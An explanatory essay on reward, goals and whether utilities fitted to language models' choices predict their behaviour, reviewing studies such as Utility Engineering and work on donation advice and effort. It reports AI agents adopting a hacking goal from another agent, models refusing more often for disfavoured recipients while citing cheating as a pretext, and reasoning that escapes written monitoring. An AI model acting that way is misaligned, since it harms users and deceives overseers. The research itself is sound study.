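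- **Some means should become ends.** If somebody learned to cook because it earned them praise, they may keep enjoying it when nobody praises them any more. Other means should lose their appeal once the original reward stops.
- **Knowing why people value something should help us predict what they will want in new situations.** American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change cost landowners little of what they cared about, but we couldn't have learned that just from their earlier preference for owning the sky.

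If some means do become ends, an AI assistant learning our values has to avoid two mistakes. It could treat a means as an end, which Marklund and colleagues showed can do a lot of damage, or it could treat an end as a means, for example by dismissing someone's love of cooking as just a way to get praise.

The evidence for the proposal is still weak. Sotala says it isn't specific enough to make new predictions, and psychologists already knew that fears can spread. In one survey, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after the researchers accounted for respondents' general worldview, but the survey doesn't show that the feelings came first. Sotala concentrates on what people like, although the brain has separate processes for liking and wanting. Sotala also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as an addict may.

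### The reward used in training

Programmers who train an AI with rewards use an actual function that assigns numbers to its behaviour. But that function is part of the training software, and the AI does not necessarily pursue what the function measures.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that training a program with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want them. During training, a reward changes the program so that it is more likely to repeat what it did before the reward. Once training is over, we can switch off the software that calculates the rewards, and the program will carry on as before.

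Levine writes that AI agents often don't adopt their training reward as their goal, especially if conditions change after training, and cites Turner's essay and experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In one experiment, a program learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards couldn't determine which one the program learned.

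There is a similar gap in evolution, which favours animals that leave more descendants, though no animal can directly observe how its actions affect that number. Sotala describes a simulation in which agents could do nothing to improve their fitness in the first half of their lives. The agents that did best had a reward function that encouraged them to practise simple skills while they were young. They practised for its own sake, but the practice improved their fitness later. Natural selection could therefore lead animals to enjoy play, even though it selects for the number of descendants they leave.

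An AI could still learn to pursue reward. We would have to find out what it pursues, and Levine thinks a theory that predicted this from the AI's training would be an important advance.

An AI can also pick up a goal after training. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which came from another AI agent rather than a human. The researchers who investigated relied on what the agents had written while reasoning about how to carry out the attack. This is one way to look inside an agent, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

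### Looking for value in the brain

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known evidence that brains store something like utilities. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices while recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. From the monkeys' choices, they worked out how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other.

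Some neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. If a monkey treats one drop of grape juice as equal to two drops of apple juice, a neuron of the second kind should respond about equally when the monkey chooses either. The responses didn't depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so the neurons weren't just controlling the movement. They behaved much more like the scores in our fruit program than like entries in a table.

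Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged this interpretation in their 2021 paper "The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)". They accept that many neurons' activity rises and falls with value. But researchers calculate value from choices, and the activity may reflect something else that varies with it, such as how much attention the monkey is paying. They think animals may usually choose by comparing options directly, or by learning what to do in each situation, without first putting a value on every option.

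The rats that suddenly wanted salt are a problem for the simplest version of this idea, because they can't just have been repeating an action that had worked before. But a brain can reassess how much it needs salt without having a single scale for comparing salt with everything else.

Even if neuroscientists never find such a scale, people may still have preferences. Dietrich and List reject Gul and Pesendorfer's mindless economics, but agree with them that economists shouldn't try to replace decision theory with neuroscience. A preference belongs to a person's psychology, and we may not be able to explain it by pointing to particular neurons.

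## Do utilities fitted to language models' choices predict what they do?

We can test directly whether a utility function that fits a language model's choices also describes values the model acts on. We can ask the model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, fit a utility function to its answers, and check whether the function predicts what the model does when given a task.

### Kayaks, poverty and the end of the world

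In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question several times and swapped the order of the options.

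The answers to a repeated question can vary, so they used a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its middle. If the kayak averages 1, a rival outcome averages 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the answers.

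The function fitted better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if the choices were made by coin toss. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the average utilities of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in a meaningful sense" as models grow.

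Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. If its choices and its stated views conflict, we need to know which of them, if either, predicts its behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues began to test whether fitted utilities predict behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences about hypothetical situations.

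They could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. As with the monkeys' neurons, this activity may vary with utility without producing the choice.

### When averaging creates a ranking

When a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter regardless of which outcome was listed first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues treated this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaged the answers across both orders so that such a choice counted as 50:50. The utility functions then fitted much better.

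Averaging has a danger, though. Suppose we ask about three outcomes in two different ways, and get these chances:

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

With either wording, the majority choices form a cycle. The averages rank the options A, B, C, but the model's choices didn't match that ranking in either case.

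In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which situation was morally worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. There were six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, so each model judged 12 sets of 21 pairs, making 60 sets in all. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of asking the questions repeatedly.

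| What the choices in a set have to fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice | 13 |

Choices made by coin toss would pass the first test about once in 400 sets, so 36 passes out of 60 is strong evidence of some structure. But the structure was unstable. Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

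When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings. These averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

Some of this variation may be reasonable. A model could sensibly rank loyalty above fairness in one set of stories and below it in another, since the stories differ. A change that depends only on which story comes first is harder to defend. The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to models that can.

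This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who asked about different outcomes and found that the fitted utilities barely changed when they translated or reworded the questions. But a user presents the options in only one order, and an average over both orders may predict the model's answer poorly.

### Does the ranking extend to new outcomes?

Researchers usually check a fitted utility function on pairs they left out of the fitting. This does test the function, but the test is easy because both outcomes in a left-out pair also appear in other pairs, so the function already has a number for each. It has no number for a new outcome, just as the fruit programs had no entry for an eleventh fruit. To predict a choice involving a new outcome, we have to know which features of the highly ranked outcomes led the model to choose them.

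In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making outcomes better or worse in small steps. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one important property. Together with the original, these formed a ladder of seven versions, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another AI.

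They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. So as we go up the ladder, the share of times the model picks the generator should never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

This condition is called strict monotonicity. Shares of 10, 20, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent pass, but if the 70 were a 55, the sequence would fail because 55 is lower than 60. Each model produced 3,000 sequences, one for each combination of ladder and comparison statement.

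| Model | Sequences that passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but not GLM-4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini in both columns, so consistency on this test didn't always increase with model size.

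The models could tell which version on a ladder was better. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose between two versions directly, it picked the better one 99 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning. If it prefers an excellent generator to a good one, the good one to a holiday, and the holiday to the excellent generator, its preferences form a cycle.

Two differences help explain why cycles are so rare among Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes when these failures are so common. First, a random triple usually contains very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Second, a sequence has six steps, and a single reversal fails it. If each step independently had a 14 per cent chance of a reversal, only about 41 per cent of sequences would pass, which is GPT-5.4's score without reasoning. The models did respond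 to the ladders in general, because a version's position helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back, but they didn't respond in a consistent order.

The test also has a weakness similar to the problem with constant utility functions, because a flat sequence passes. A model that answered "A" to everything would pick the generator half the time at every step and score 100 per cent. Some flat sequences are sensible, since no generator is worth an asteroid strike. But Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score, also had the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable trend, at 58 per cent. Reasoning lowered that share for GPT-5.4 from 77 to 66 per cent. Part of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from flatter sequences instead of better-ordered ones.

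### Would a model work for what it prefers?

Even a ranking that held perfectly for new outcomes might predict only how a model answers questions about outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same noisy utility function. The outcomes were political policies and rescues of people or animals. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

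Next, they told each model that it was entering a writing competition, and that if its piece won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. For example, a model might write an essay in favour of replacing street parking with bicycle lanes, knowing that a win would save the lives of 60 giant pandas. The other tasks were summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The model did each task once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other AI models then judged which piece was better, without being told which outcome each was written for.

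The researchers also ran three comparisons that didn't depend on the model's ranking. In one, they added an instruction to try as hard as possible. In another, they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". In the third, success would pay for something harmful, such as developing biological weapons to attack particular ethnic groups, and they compared this with a competition with no stated cause. They left out cases where the model refused.

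| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

If the models had worked harder for the outcomes they preferred, the first figure should have been well above 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

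The other comparisons rule out several simple explanations:

- **The judges couldn't detect better work.** They could when the researchers told the models to try hard.
- **The models were already doing their best.** The same instruction shows that they had room to improve.
- **The models ignored the cause.** They did worse work for harmful ones.
- **The preferred outcomes weren't attractive enough.** A larger gap in utility didn't reliably make the preferred side more likely to win. The chance to save 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated cause.
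- **The models had no time to consider the offer.** Letting them reason before writing the essays made no detectable difference.

The researchers chose tasks on which such instructions worked, which makes the figure of 76.8 per cent less surprising. In the post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman explains that a similar instruction didn't improve scores on standard science, mathematics and programming tests. Choosing tasks this way doesn't weaken the main comparison, because a test of motivation needs tasks on which extra effort can affect the score.

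The interval for the main result is also consistent with a small effect, of up to about 3.6 percentage points. In the comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, the preferred side won 57.3 per cent of the time. According to Ackerman, this came entirely from the political policies, and the models seemed to be doing worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for policies they liked.

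Another explanation, suggested by a reader of the post, is that the models could probably tell the offer was fake. You might sincerely prefer saving pandas to saving jellyfish and still not try harder in an essay contest when a stranger promises to save some pandas if you win. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work, and that their written reasoning showed belief in the offer much more often than suspicion.

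This is only a partial answer. A model could do worse work after reading about biological weapons because its training has taught it to avoid the subject, even if it doesn't believe anyone will build them. The researchers chose those causes for this reason. A model's written reasoning may also leave out a doubt that affects what it does. A better test would give models good evidence that the sponsor will pay, or look for signs of disbelief in their internal activity.

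### Donation advice and reading tests

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour but not others. They asked five models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, then started new conversations in which a user wanted help.

The models' preferences predicted their advice very well. When the user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the rank correlations between the models' preferences and their recommendations were between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user could not tell that the refusal was related to the model's preferences.

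Advice is a real action that could send money to one charity instead of another. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, so a model could answer both the same way without wanting either recipient to get the money. The researchers also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

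In another test, a user asked for help with yes-or-no questions about short passages, and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. A third was slightly less accurate, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of two sets of questions. The other two models showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

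Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks in which models had to search for information or solve hacking puzzles. They found no effect of preferences, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

Results for refusals during the reading test were also mixed. One model refused more often when it liked the recipient less, and another did the opposite. Sometimes a model gave cheating as its reason for refusing when the pattern of refusals suggested that the reason was how much it liked the recipient.

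### No values, hidden values or a bad question?

The simplest explanation is that the models have no values behind these choices. They may have learned from human writing that people would save a panda before a cockroach, and repeat that ranking when asked. Slama and colleagues think their own results probably reflect learned associations like this. Such associations would explain why the rankings predict advice but not effort, and why they can change with the order of the options.

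But the same results fit a model whose values affect only some of what it does. Companies train language models heavily to be helpful, and this training may override a preference for one charity over another when a user needs a correct answer. A human translator who loves pandas might do equally careful work for every client. If so, the preferences should have more effect in models with less of this training, or in tasks where it isn't clear what would help the user. Slama and colleagues suggest testing both. If the preferences are only learned associations, there is less reason to expect these differences.

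Asking a model which state of the world it prefers may also be a poor way to measure its values, because the answer doesn't tell us what the model would give up for that state, or whether it would do anything to bring it about. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in humans, broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly, and that asking people what they intend to do in a particular case works much better. It compares questions about traits with questions about intentions in language models.

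We could instead infer utilities from decisions that resemble the ones we want to predict. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then work out which weights on the different kinds of error best explain its decisions. Suppose a model orders further tests whenever it thinks a patient has more than a 10 per cent chance of being ill. It is acting as if missing an illness were nine times as bad as testing a healthy person, even if it states different priorities when asked.

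*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this approach, since preferences and patterns of error inferred from one game helped predict choices in another. However, models seemed to care less about other people and the environment in strategic games than in questions designed to measure their preferences, and in the games they favoured their own payoffs more than the fitted utilities predicted.

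A utility function fitted to a model's choices in one game can predict its choices in another. But in the games, as in the forced choices, the model picks from a list of options. We would still have to check whether a model works harder on an essay when the reward is something it chose in a game.
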